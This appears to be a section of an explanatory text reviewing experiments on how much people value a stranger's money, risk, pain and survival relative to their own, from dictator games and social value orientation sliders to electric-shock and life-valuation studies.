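In *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), 176 economics students each divided tokens between themselves and another person in eight or eleven problems. In one problem, they had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to them if they kept it and 2 points to the other person if they passed it on. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly drawn problem per student.

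| Cost to the student of giving the stranger $1 | Average share of tokens passed |
|---|---|
| $4.00 | 9% |
| $3.00 | 20% |
| $2.00 | 21% |
| $1.00 | 17% to 24% |
| $0.50 | 30% to 32% |
| $0.33 | 32% |
| $0.25 | 37% |

Only the 34 students in the last session faced the highest and lowest prices. Among the prices that everyone faced, a ninefold fall from $3 to 33 cents raised the average share of tokens passed from 20% to 32%. This average understates how much individuals responded, because it combines people who moved in opposite directions. Twenty-five students always gave both sides the same amount of money, which meant passing 30 of their 40 tokens at $3 but only 10 at 33 cents. They accounted for more than half of the tokens passed at $3. Another 11 students gave all their tokens to whichever side would get more money from them, so they passed none at $3 and all 40 at 33 cents.

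Another 40 students, or 23%, kept everything every time. This shows only that they wouldn't pay 33 cents (or 25 cents, in the last session) to give a stranger a dollar, so their w could be anywhere below that. Andreoni and Miller call these students perfectly selfish, but acknowledge in a footnote that some might have given at prices outside the range tested.

The students were very consistent. Eighteen broke at least one of the revealed preference rules, but for most of the 18 a tiny change to one choice would have removed the contradiction. Only three scored below 0.95 on Afriat's efficiency index. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who divided the tokens at random, 78% broke the rules with eight problems and 95% with eleven.

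The other 100 students matched none of the three patterns exactly. Andreoni and Miller grouped them by closest pattern, then fitted the constant-elasticity function to each group. Their estimates imply the following weights on others.

| Closest pattern | Students | w when both have the same | w with four times as much as the stranger | w with half as much as the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 43 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
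| Equalise | 28.5 | 0.53 | 3.4 | 0.21 |
| Maximise the total | 28.5 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 0.59 |

(One student was equally close to two patterns and counts as half a person in each.) The near-equalisers have the highest w of the three groups when they are well ahead and the lowest when they are behind. So which group is the most generous depends on who has more to begin with.

Some people's w is below zero. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of tokens and let students choose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the stranger, a value of 10 cents would pay them $1 and $13. Seven of the 34 students gave up money to make the stranger poorer, choosing a value of 5 cents on average, which would pay 50 cents and $6.50. Slight malice is enough to lead to this choice, since it only requires a w below −1/13, or about −0.08.

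### Fifty choices per person

Eight choices are too few to estimate a separate function for each person with much confidence. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) therefore had each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 choices on a computer. For each choice, the student saw a graph with their own tokens on one axis and a stranger's on the other, and clicked on the combination they wanted. The computer drew the prices and budgets at random.

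Fifty choices also test consistency much more strictly. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, and their average efficiency index was 0.60. With only eight random budgets, random choosers average 0.91, so a high score in a short experiment is weaker evidence of consistency. Fifty-four students scored above 0.90, compared with only 12 of the 25,000 random choosers. Only eight students had no violations, and all eight kept everything.

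Twenty students (26%) were perfectly selfish, close to Andreoni and Miller's 23%. On average, the students gave up 21% of what they could have had. Fisman and colleagues then set aside the selfish and the least consistent students and estimated the constant-elasticity function separately for each of the other 45. Twenty-two of these spent a larger share of their budget on the stranger when giving was cheap, which raises the total that the two people receive. Fourteen spent a smaller share when giving was cheap, which narrows the gap between the two people. Five spent roughly the same share at any price. Of the remaining four, two came close to maximising the total and two came close to equalising the two amounts.

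The journal version, *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), adds budgets that involve a third person. These budgets separate how much people give up for others from how they divide money between others. Someone could care a lot about fairness between two strangers and still have a w near zero.

### Sorting people into types

Andreoni and Miller chose their three patterns in advance, but *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), by Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk, derives its types from the data. It uses a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights on others and its own tendency to make mistakes. The model estimates the weights and the size of each type together, then calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type.

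Participants fell into three types. Roughly 40% were strongly altruistic, about half were moderately altruistic, and the rest disliked being behind so much that they put a large negative weight on the money of anyone who had more than they did. All three types valued the other person's money more when they were ahead than when they were behind. The types were stable when the same people were tested again three months later, and estimating a separate set of weights for each person predicted new choices only slightly better than the three types did.

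No purely selfish type appeared, but this may not contradict the two earlier experiments. A person with a w of 0.15 would keep every token at Andreoni and Miller's prices, but a mixture model based on offers that made giving less expensive would class them as moderately altruistic. A model with so few types will also tend to group a small number of purely selfish people with the most similar type.

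Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences* (2022) combined published estimates for the envy and guilt model that Saito extended to risk. The average α (envy) was about 0.43 and the average β (guilt) about 0.29. With these averages, w is β/(1 − β), or 0.41, for someone who is ahead, and −α/(1 + α), or −0.30, for someone who is behind. The 0.41 is probably the best single estimate of how much an average participant values a stranger's dollar. The −0.30 is harder to interpret, because a minority who strongly dislike being behind can make the average negative even if most people's weights are positive.

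### Social value orientation

Psychologists have their own name for this trait, social value orientation, and their own ways of measuring it. The most reliable is the slider that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. It shows the respondent six lines, one at a time, and each point on a line is a payment to the respondent and a payment to another person. The lines connect four points in every possible pair. With the respondent's payment first, they are (85, 85), (100, 50), (50, 100) and (85, 15). The respondent marks the best point on each line, and the score is an angle:

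$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

where $\bar{A}_s$ is the average payment that the respondent chose for themselves and $\bar{A}_o$ the average they chose for the other person.

Someone with a constant w of 0.5 would pick (85, 85) on the three lines that include it, (100, 50) on two of the other three, and (50, 100) over (85, 15) on the remaining line. These choices give an average of 84.17 to themselves and 75.83 to the other person, so their score is arctan(25.83/34.17), or 37.1 degrees. Murphy and colleagues classify scores between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees as prosocial.

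Repeating the calculation for other weights shows how coarse the score is for people with a constant w.

| w | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.3° | Competitive |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.8° | Individualistic |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.8° | Individualistic |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.6° | Prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.1° | Prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.9° | Prosocial |
| Above 2.33 | 61.4° | Altruistic |

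Someone classed as an "individualist" may value a stranger's dollar at 40 cents, and everyone who values it between 43 cents and a dollar gets the same score of 37.1 degrees. Someone who always picks the most equal split also scores about 37 degrees, although the value they place on a stranger's dollar varies. Murphy and colleagues wrote nine extra questions to distinguish people who want equal payments from people who want the largest total.

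In the study's sample of 56 people, about 59% were prosocial and 35% individualistic, averaged across three instruments. The most common score on the slider was 7.8 degrees. People with this score gave the other person 85 instead of 15 when it cost them nothing, and otherwise chose the most money for themselves.

Slider scores are fairly stable. When 46 people took the slider twice, a week apart, the correlation between the two scores was 0.915, and 89% of them stayed in the same category. An older instrument, the Ring Measure, had a correlation of only 0.599 over two weeks. Among 495 people who took the slider every month for half a year, every correlation between months was at least 0.66. The slider and the Ring Measure agree only moderately. They put people in the same category 75% of the time, and the correlations between their scores averaged 0.649.

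*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study of 88 students, also found that the slider had the highest retest reliability, but that it sorts random answers into the categories unevenly. This may be because someone who marks the middle of every line scores 22.6 degrees, just inside the prosocial range. A careless respondent is therefore likely to be classified as an individualist or a prosocial, and very unlikely to be classified as anything else.

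### One slider position for each w

Other psychologists call w a welfare trade-off ratio and measure it with something like a price list, offering Alice a series of choices, such as $5 for herself or $10 for Bob. This is slow, and Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) calculate in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* that it takes 49 such choices to measure a w between −2 and 3 to within 0.1.

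Their alternative, the Lambda Slider, needs one answer. As Alice moves the slider to position x, the payments change according to

$$\text{Alice gets } b_s - a x^2, \qquad \text{Bob gets } b_t + 2 a x$$

where a, $b_s$ and $b_t$ are constants. Near position x, moving the slider slightly to the right gives Bob 2a for each unit of movement and costs Alice 2ax. In other words, giving Bob one more point costs her x points. She should keep moving right as long as that price is below her w and stop when they are equal, so the position where she stops is her w.

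In the first experiment, the slider ran from −2 to 2, with a = 11.25, $b_s$ = 70 and $b_t$ = 50. Position 0 paid Alice 70, the most she could get, and Bob 50. Position 1 paid Alice 58.75 and Bob 72.5. Position −1 also paid Alice 58.75 but paid Bob only 27.5, so by choosing it she would give up money to reduce his payment.

Thirty people used the slider to make hypothetical divisions with ten people they knew, from family to adversaries. The average w was 0.86 toward the person they were closest to and −0.86 toward the most distant. When they repeated a question later in the session, the two answers had a correlation of 0.859, compared with 0.952 for the six-question slider. Qi and colleagues estimate that averaging three answers would raise the 0.859 to 0.948. Results from the two sliders agreed well, with a correlation of 0.866.

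These correlations are high partly because the list included people as different as a sister and an enemy, who are easy to rank the same way twice. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.11, so a correlation of 0.859 implies a random error in each answer with a standard deviation of about 0.42. If everyone on the list had been a stranger, and true weights had varied with a standard deviation of only 0.4, the same error would have lowered the correlation to about 0.48.

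A person could answer reliably but inaccurately by giving the same wrong answer every time. For example, people might ignore the payments and treat the slider as a scale from "very mean" on the left to "very nice" on the right. Qi and colleagues tested this by shifting the slider's range, so that the same physical position stood for a different w. People moved the slider to compensate. They didn't compensate fully, but they did so far more than they would have if they had been choosing a degree of niceness.

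In a third experiment, with 76 people, the payments mattered in a more troublesome way. When Alice was certain to end up with more than Bob, the average answer was 1.04. When she was certain to end up with less, it was 0.08. Qi and colleagues treat the gap as a bias due to dislike of inequality. They add a term κ to the utility function for the size of the gap between the two payments, and they show how to recover both numbers from two answers, $x_1$ when ahead and $x_2$ when behind:

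$$\lambda = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2}{2 + x_1 + x_2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2 + x_1 + x_2}$$

A person whose answers matched the two averages would have a λ of 0.41 and a κ of 0.31. If w is the rate at which someone will trade their own money for Bob's, this person's w is about 1 when they are ahead and close to 0 when they are behind. So 0.41 isn't obviously the true weight, with the other two being distortions. Which figure to use depends on the situation being predicted.

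### When dictators can also take

A more basic objection is that dictator games may create the generosity they measure. John List tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). He gave the dictator and a stranger $5 each, then gave the dictator another $5 to share, and about 70% of dictators gave something. In a second version, dictators could also take $1 from the stranger, and about 35% gave. When they could take up to $5, about 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley found similar reversals in *Dictator Game Giving* (2008), and suggested that people infer from the options what the experimenter expects of them.

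A fall in average giving alone could be explained by some dictators who gave nothing in the first version but wanted to take, which the second version allows. The fall in the number of givers is harder to explain. Someone who gives $1 when they could give nothing prefers giving $1. Both options are still available when taking is allowed, so this person has no reason to switch to giving nothing. They might switch to taking, but not if their utility function is concave, like those economists fit to these experiments.

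One reply is that the option to take changes what people believe about who owns the money. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues tested this with a broad sample of Danish adults in *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2013), making ownership clear from the start. The option to take still reduced giving. They concluded that people may want to show that they are not entirely selfish, or may follow a norm that depends on the options. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice in the standard game, but it looks restrained when the dictator could also have taken the stranger's money.

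Andreoni and Miller's general model allows for List's result. It includes a list of the game's features, such as anonymity and wording, and they expected preferences to be consistent for any given set of features and to shift when the features change. On this view, w is still meaningful, but a w measured with one menu of options may not apply to another. *The Context of Choice* (Dai, 2026) reports that people's preferences about dividing money also changed after they saw cues such as the most that any participant had given. But if every change in the setting can produce a new w, the estimates predict little beyond the experiments they come from.

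The psychologists' sliders avoid part of the problem, because neither person owns anything at the start and no position counts as giving or taking. But for the same reason, they can't measure a difference between giving and taking, and List's results suggest that there is one. Some of his dictators neither gave nor took, which left them with $10 and the stranger with $5. Declining to give a dollar implies a w of at most 1, and declining to take one implies a w of at least 1. So many people are unlikely to have a w of exactly 1, so they probably put a higher weight on a loss they would cause than on a gain they could provide. In the survival quiz, people decide whether to accept a worse chance for others in return for a better chance of their own, which is closer to taking than to giving, so a w from an ordinary dictator game may be too low for the quiz.

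### From dollars to survival

These experiments also can't distinguish between high values of w. Andreoni and Miller's highest price was $4 for each dollar the stranger received, so their experiment couldn't distinguish a w of 5 from a w of 5,000. The limit is 2.33 for the six-question slider and 2 for the standard Lambda Slider. These limits are usually high enough for studying how people divide money with strangers. But the person in the survival quiz who accepts a tiny added risk to others could have a w of up to 80,000, and nearly all of that range is too high for these instruments to measure.

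In most of Andreoni and Miller's sessions, the students earned less than $10 on average. A meta-analysis by Amanda Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay (2019) found that dictators give a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger. But nobody in these studies risked anything they couldn't live without, so we can't confidently extend this trend to choices about survival.

People can also give away or earn money after the experiment. A dictator who keeps $10 may plan to give it to someone who needs it more than another student does, and one who gives $5 away can earn it back. In either case, the choice in the laboratory doesn't fully show how much they care about others. A lost chance of living can't be made up for later, whether a person gives up their own or takes someone else's.

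Finally, the weight a person gives to someone else's dollars isn't a measure of the weight she gives to that person's life. How much Ruth values a dollar for a stranger depends on how much she thinks the stranger needs it. She may reasonably think that a fellow student can do without the dollar, but she can hardly think that about the stranger's life. She might keep every token in Andreoni and Miller's experiment and still refuse to raise her own chance of survival by one percentage point if doing so lowered the stranger's by two.

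## Experiments in which others bear risk or pain

The other people in the survival quiz could lose a chance of living, whereas the stranger in an ordinary dictator game has nothing to lose. Some experiments come closer to the quiz by giving the stranger a gamble instead of cash, or by making somebody else bear a loss or a painful shock when the chooser gains.

### Pricing a stranger's gamble

Experiments on how people treat risks to others usually let participants choose between a gamble and a sure sum for a stranger, with no effect on their own pay. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, call this having no skin in the game. They object that participants who don't care about the stranger have no incentive to answer carefully and may click at random, and the experimenter can't tell random clicks from considered ones. Such choices also can't be used to measure w, because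 they only compare one outcome for the stranger with another.

Agranov and colleagues instead use three price lists to value whatever the stranger receives in terms of the chooser's own money. Their January 2026 draft gives an example of how the lists work together.

1. The participant finds a sure sum and a gamble that they like equally well for themselves, such as $9 for certain and a 50% chance of $18.50.
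2. The stranger can now have the sure sum, doubled to $18. The participant states how much money of their own they would need to prefer taking that instead. Call this amount y.
3. The stranger can have the gamble, doubled to a 50% chance of $37. The participant again states how much of their own money would be as good. Call this z.

We can compare y and z because both are amounts of the participant's own money. The participant liked the $9 and the gamble equally when both were for themselves, so if they treat the stranger's risks like their own, y and z should be equal. A higher y means they are more cautious on the stranger's behalf, and a higher z means they are less cautious. The second list also gives an indifference point for w. A participant whose y is $9 values $18 for the stranger as much as $9 for themselves, so their average w is 0.5.

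In March 2025, 300 American adults completed 20 price lists online, ten about gambles and ten about delayed payments. One participant in five got a bonus based on their choice in one row of one list. After dropping 33 people who had repeatedly chosen plainly worse options, Agranov and colleagues classed someone as selfish if, in at least two of six questions, they preferred any payoff for themselves, however small, to any benefit for the stranger. On the gambles, 54 of the remaining 267 (20%) met this test, close to the shares found by Andreoni and Miller and by Fisman and colleagues. But the new bound on w is much tighter, because someone who takes $1 when the stranger could have had $18 has a w below about 0.06, whereas Andreoni and Miller's selfish students had only refused to pay 25 or 33 cents for each dollar the other person would get.

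Only 31 people (12%) were selfish about delayed payments. The overlap between the two groups implies that 26 people were selfish about gambles but not about delays. They may have used the risk as an excuse, as donors to charity sometimes do, but the test for selfishness was also stricter for delayed payments, because those lists moved in steps of 50 cents instead of $1.

The table compares the two methods for the participants who were not selfish.

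| Treatment of the stranger's risk | 50% gamble, priced in own money | 50% gamble, costless choice | 80% gamble, priced in own money | 80% gamble, costless choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious than with their own | 45% | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| The same | 31% | 12% | 33% | 8% |
| Less cautious | 24% | 63% | 28% | 56% |

The largest group of participants is more cautious for the stranger than for themselves when they have something at stake in the choice, but most people appear less cautious for the stranger when they have nothing at stake. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk for somebody else in the second case. They also found that selfish participants answered the questions with nothing at stake much as everyone else did, which supports their complaint that such answers reveal little about concern for others.

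The lists could explain some of the gap. According to the January draft by Agranov and colleagues, the costless list ran from $0 to $26, with $13 in the middle, while the list for the participant's own gamble ran from $18 down to $0, with $9 in the middle. Anyone who tends to click near the middle of a list will therefore look less cautious for the stranger than for themselves. The lists for y and z covered the same range, so the same habit makes them more alike.

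Scaling up the stranger's payments by a factor of 1.5 or 2 causes a different problem. Suppose a participant values a 50% chance of $20 at $6 and is proportionally more cautious when the stakes are higher. Under one standard utility function (constant absolute risk aversion), they would value a 50% chance of $40 at only about $7.40, well short of double the $6, whoever receives the money. They would therefore look more cautious for strangers even though they treat everybody's risks alike. The costless task avoids this bias because it doesn't scale the payments.

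Agranov and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the answers, in which a sum x is worth x to the power θ and a lower θ means more aversion to risk. They estimated θ at 0.62 for the participant's own money and 0.55 for the stranger's. The function has no separate weight (w) on the stranger, so a low w can look like caution. At $18, an exponent of 0.55 has the same effect as an exponent of 0.62 with a weight of about 0.8. This may be why 81% of people are more cautious for the stranger in the fitted model, but 45% or less are in the direct comparison.

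As a final test, Agranov and colleagues used each method to predict answers to a held-back question in which participants chose between a sure sum for themselves and a gamble for the stranger. Their method had a significantly lower error. This is a good reason to use it for predicting real trade-offs, but little evidence that it measures attitudes to risk better. Like the lists for y and z, the held-back question traded the participant's money against the stranger's. The costless task involved no such trade-off, so estimates based on it contained no information about how much participants would give up.

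### Caution on other people's behalf

Earlier experiments had produced mixed results on whether people take more risks for others than for themselves. According to the review by Agranov and colleagues, Chakravarty and co-authors found that people were less risk-averse with a stranger's money than with their own, while Reynolds and co-authors found them more cautious when they chose for a group. Harrison and co-authors found no difference between group votes on gambles and individual choices, but the votes became more cautious when voters were told how risk-averse the other members were.

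Whether people take more risk for themselves or for others depends partly on the kind of risk. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) asked students what they would do in situations such as being next to a passenger with flu or in a taxi with a drunk driver. Students deciding for themselves chose the risky option 30.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for those deciding for a friend. In romantic situations, such as whether to ask an attractive person to dance, those deciding for a friend chose the risky option more often (77.2%) than those deciding for themselves (54.9%).

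Stone and colleagues explain this with social norms. People who decide for someone else tend to pick whatever their society approves of, which is caution about physical safety and risk-taking in romance. When they decide for themselves, they also consider how much trouble it would be to change seats. A separate group predicted that friends would take the risky option 32.4% of the time in the safety scenarios, about as often as students did for themselves, so the students weren't simply guessing what their friends wanted. All of these choices were hypothetical, and Stone and colleagues had picked scenarios in which students in an earlier survey clearly approved of one option. Still, the same norm probably applies to survival, since it is a matter of physical safety.

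Apparent caution on another person's behalf can also come from ill will or indifference. In Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, people learned what decks of cards paid by sampling from them, then chose decks for themselves and for another participant. When the riskier deck paid £2 more on average, they chose the safer one 35 percentage points more often for the other person than for themselves. When both decks paid the same on average, there was no such difference. A norm of caution should have produced a difference in both cases.

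Olschewski and colleagues then looked at choices where one deck paid about £4 more on average and was no riskier. People took it about 95% of the time for themselves but only half the time for the other person. Those who tended to leave the other person with the worse deck were the only ones who seemed more cautious on others' behalf. The researchers call them anti-social, and report that people behaved less anti-socially when there was no uncertainty about the outcomes. Some may just have been careless, since choosing for someone else cost them nothing and random clicking also picks the better deck half the time.

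People can become less cautious on others' behalf when they have something to gain. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) paid decision-makers in ways that rewarded them for exposing others to risk. The decision-makers responded strongly to these incentives, though altruistic people responded less.

Studies therefore disagree partly because "more cautious for others" can mean that people follow a norm, shortchange the other person, or have no reason to gamble with that person's money. None of these implies a high w. A guardian might refuse every gamble with a child's savings and still value the child's dollar at ten cents. Under expected utility, answers to the survival quiz depend on how much people mind making others worse off, not on their aversion to risk.

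### When one person's risk costs another money

A 2021 experiment adapted a common investment task in which people decide how much of a sum to put at risk. Each unit a participant risked also brought a cost or a benefit to another member of their group, with costs ranging from a tenth of a unit to a full unit. Participants who imposed costs without receiving any seemed to dislike causing harm, but a tenfold difference in the size of the harm had no clear effect on their behaviour.

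Participants who both imposed and received costs also took less risk than when the effects were beneficial, and for them the size of the cost did matter. But this may not show concern for others, because they bore costs themselves. People who only received costs took less risk too, even though their decisions harmed nobody. In *Risk externalities and gender*, Cavalcanti, Fleming and Leibbrandt also found that both men and women were less willing to take risks that imposed costs on others, so this aversion seems fairly robust.

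People who dislike causing any harm, whatever its size, can appear to have a very large w. Suppose a reader of the quiz has a w of 1, but also counts harming the others at all as equal to losing 5 points of their own chance of survival. If an offer takes 10 points from the others, this reader wants at least 15 in return, which looks like a w of 1.5. If it takes 0.001 of a point, they want just over 5, which looks like a w of about 5,000. Finding indifference points for harms of different sizes separates w from this fixed dislike. This reader wants 10 points in return for a harm of 5 and 15 for a harm of 10. Each extra point of harm raises the amount they want by one point, so w is 1, and the remaining 5 points are the fixed part.

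Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017), in *One, Two, Many*, tested whether people consider how many others their choices harm. A decision-maker could provide a good that benefited either herself or one other person, while every member of a group, whose size varied, paid part of the cost. People still provided the good when the group was so large that the total cost far exceeded the benefit, whether or not they gained anything themselves. Up to two thirds gave similar weight to small and large groups, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *One, two, many* (2016).

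To see how this affects w, suppose a good is worth $10 to the decision-maker and costs each payer $2. Someone with a w of 1 for every payer should stop providing it once there are more than five of them. Someone who looks only at the $2 will provide it whether there is one payer or fifty. With fifty, she causes $100 of losses for a $10 gain, so an observer who adds up the losses will conclude that her w is at most 0.1. Yet she might refuse to take $11 from a single payer for the same gain, which would imply a w of at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Us and Them*, an earlier version of the work, point out that the same utility function can produce both altruism toward one person and behaviour that harms a large group. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a doctor chooses a treatment whose cost falls on everyone who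 pays for the insurance.

These results make small risks to others especially hard to interpret. In the quiz's graded trade, the others' chance of survival falls by 0.001 of a percentage point. A reader who sees this as harming others may refuse mainly for that reason, even if the size of the harm hardly matters to the reader. A reader who accepts may do so whether there are ten others or eight billion, so a weight per person may not describe their attitude at all. An experimenter has to vary the number to find out whether it matters to someone. However, Schumacher's payers each lost a small amount for certain, while the others in the quiz share a small chance of losing everything, and people may respond to these differently.

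### Money for electric shocks

Pain is closer to death than losing money is, and researchers can inflict it safely in a laboratory. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that either they or an anonymous stranger would receive. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, which psychologists call hyperaltruism.

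A later experiment by Crockett's group, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), shows how the task works. In each trial, the participant chose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the participant, but in half the trials the shocks went to the stranger. One option took effect automatically unless the participant pressed a key within six seconds. This default was the option with more shocks in half the trials, and the one with fewer in the rest, so a reluctance to act couldn't produce the result. People who took a placebo gave up about 10p more to prevent each shock to the stranger than to prevent each shock to themselves.

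The ratio of the two prices gives a w for pain. Someone who needs 40p to accept another shock for themselves and 50p to accept one for the stranger has a w of 1.25. In the money experiments, the average w was about 0.41 for people who were ahead and negative for people who were behind.

People can be hyperaltruistic and still choose to harm a stranger for money. In an online version with imaginary shocks, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that participants chose fewer shocks in 46% of the trials where a stranger would suffer and in 37% of the trials where they would suffer themselves, so they still took the extra money in most of the trials that hurt the stranger. A w above 1 may partly reflect uncertainty. People know how well they tolerate a shock but have to guess how much it hurts somebody else, and they may choose fewer shocks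 for the other person to be safe.

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated the result, with participants giving up money to spare others from shocks, but also found that participants were unwilling to take shocks themselves so that others could gain. They call this combination "egoistically biased altruism".

The two results are compatible, because they measure different weights. Imagine a participant with these prices:

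| What happens | Smallest payment that makes it acceptable |
|---|---|
| The participant gets a shock and is paid | 30p |
| The stranger gets a shock and the participant is paid | 40p |
| The participant gets a shock and the stranger is paid | £1 |

The first two rows compare the stranger's pain with the participant's own, and give a w of 40/30, or about 1.33. The first and last rows compare the stranger's money with the participant's own, and give a w of 30/100, or 0.3. These answers don't conflict, because this person puts a high weight on harm they would cause and a low weight on benefits they could provide. Some of the gap could also come from the difference between pain and money as goods. But List's dictators, many of whom neither gave money nor took it, showed a similar gap when only money was at stake.

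If the same two weights applied to survival, a person's answers to the quiz would depend on which option they saw as the existing situation. If a reader choosing between A and B sees A as the existing situation, switching to B would harm the others. The reader would gain 5 points and the others would lose 10, which count as 13.3, so the reader stays with A. If the reader sees B as the existing situation, switching to A would be a sacrifice. The reader would lose 5 points and the others would gain 10, which count as only 3, so the reader stays with B. The quiz doesn't specify a starting point, so two people with identical values could answer it differently.

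Even the high weight people put on causing harm depends on whether they do it to gain money or to avoid losing it. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) compared the usual shock task, in which participants earn more money by giving more shocks, with a version in which they lose less money by giving more shocks. In the second version, hyperaltruism effectively disappeared. Participants who took the hormone oxytocin saw the task more as a matter of harming others, and their hyperaltruism returned. Someone who lets other people's chances of survival fall in order to stay alive is also avoiding a loss, so the w above 1 that Crockett and colleagues found among people who could profit from a stranger's pain may be too high for that person.

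## Hypothetical choices about lives

Experiments on trading one life against another have to use hypothetical questions. Economists and health researchers ask these questions mainly to help governments decide how much to spend on safety and medical care. Few of their studies were designed to measure w, but we can work it out from the results of some of them.

### Paying for safety

One standard question is how much someone would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Dividing the payment by the risk reduction gives the value of a statistical life, which is what a large group of such people would together pay to prevent one death among them. In *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions* (2026), Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues asked 1,299 Polish adults to choose between imaginary drugs that would prevent one, two or four deaths per 1,000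 people over ten years, at various yearly prices. In this format, called a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them. Someone who would pay 120 zloty a year to lower their ten-year risk by 1 in 1,000 would spend 1,200 zloty in total, which puts the value of a statistical life at 1.2 million zloty.

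That figure covers only the payer's own safety. To get w, we also have to ask how much they would pay for the same reduction in someone else's risk. Suppose Ruth would pay $100 a year to cut her own risk of dying by 4 in 100,000, and $60 to cut a stranger's by the same amount. She values a statistical life at $2.5 million if it is her own and $1.5 million if it is the stranger's, so her w is 0.6.

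Her w for money may be different. Say she values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents, and the stranger would also pay $100 for the risk reduction. If Ruth cared only about how well off the stranger is by their own standards, the reduction would be worth $20 to her. The other $40 reflects her concern for the stranger's safety in particular. Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, calls such people "safety-focused" altruists and points out that if they are common, conventional cost-benefit analysis undervalues life. If most altruists care more about other people's wealth, the analysis overvalues life. Andersson and Lindberg found evidence that people are not purely selfish about road safety. But when everyone must pay the same tax for a safety measure, a low answer can also reflect concern for others, because the respondent may not want to force the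 cost on them.

### Putting the respondent among those at risk

Person trade-off questions don't involve money. For example, one might ask how many people doctors would have to cure of blindness to do as much good as saving ten lives. Someone who answers 50 values one cure a fifth as much as saving one life. The respondent belongs to neither group, so the answer can't be used to estimate w.

People also care about how benefits are spread. *The Efficiency-Equity Trade-off, Self-Interest, and Moral Principles in Health and Safety Valuation*, a review by Arroyos-Calvera, Covey and colleagues, reports that Ubel and co-authors found that 41% to 56% of respondents would offer a cheap screening test to everybody, even though a better test for part of the population would save 100 more lives. In later work by Ubel's group, respondents mostly chose the option that saved more people unless the fairer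 one reached the whole population.

Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 322 UK residents imagined a city with bacteria in its water. The city's East and West zones each had 100,000 inhabitants, and without treatment the bacteria would harm 18 people in the East and 28 in the West. Half of the participants learned that they lived in the East, and the rest had no connection to the city. Half of each group was told that the bacteria were deadly, and the other half that they caused gastroenteritis. Everyone compared four policies, two at a time.

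| Policy | Cases prevented in the East | Cases prevented in the West |
|---|---|---|
| East only | 10 | 0 |
| West only | 0 | 20 |
| Equal | 8 | 8 |
| Small | 3 | 4 |

Outsiders tended to prefer the West-only policy to the equal one, while East residents tended to prefer the equal one. But on average, even East residents preferred preventing 20 cases in the West to 10 in their own zone.

We can get a rough weight from the regression results. Among East residents considering deaths, each death that a policy prevented in either zone multiplied the odds in its favour by about 1.135, and each death prevented in the East multiplied them by a further 1.059. The logarithms of these numbers are 0.127 and 0.057. Leaving aside the separate effect of equality, the weight on a death in the other zone is

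$$w = \frac{0.127}{0.127 + 0.057} \approx 0.69$$

For outsiders, the same calculation gives a death in the West about 1.22 times the weight of one in the East, probably because people in the West faced the higher risk. Several of the effects behind these figures were not statistically significant, so the figures are only illustrative.

The w of 0.69 compares deaths in two zones of 100,000 people, so it is not a w per person. Preventing one death in the East lowers a resident's own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Living in the East raised the value of an East death from 0.82 West deaths to 1.45, an increase of 0.63. If concern for their own survival explained the whole increase, residents valued their own lives as much as the lives of about 63,000 strangers, and their w per person was about 0.000016. It seems more likely that they were also thinking of their families and neighbours, or that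 they sided with their own zone without considering how little they would personally benefit. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they are compatible with a w per person anywhere from about 0.000016 to 0.69.

Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues also asked participants which principles should guide the decision. East residents and outsiders gave similar answers, even though living in the East changed which policies people chose. The residents ranked self-interest last.

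### What people want for themselves and for others

The definition of w assumes that a gain is the same good whoever receives it. Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this assumption in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*. They randomly assigned 4,029 people in the UK to one of two nearly identical surveys. In one, respondents chose between two lives for themselves. In the other, they chose which of two lives policymakers should try to bring about for a group of people. The lives differed in physical health, emotional problems, loneliness, housing, neighbourhood safety, employment and spending money.

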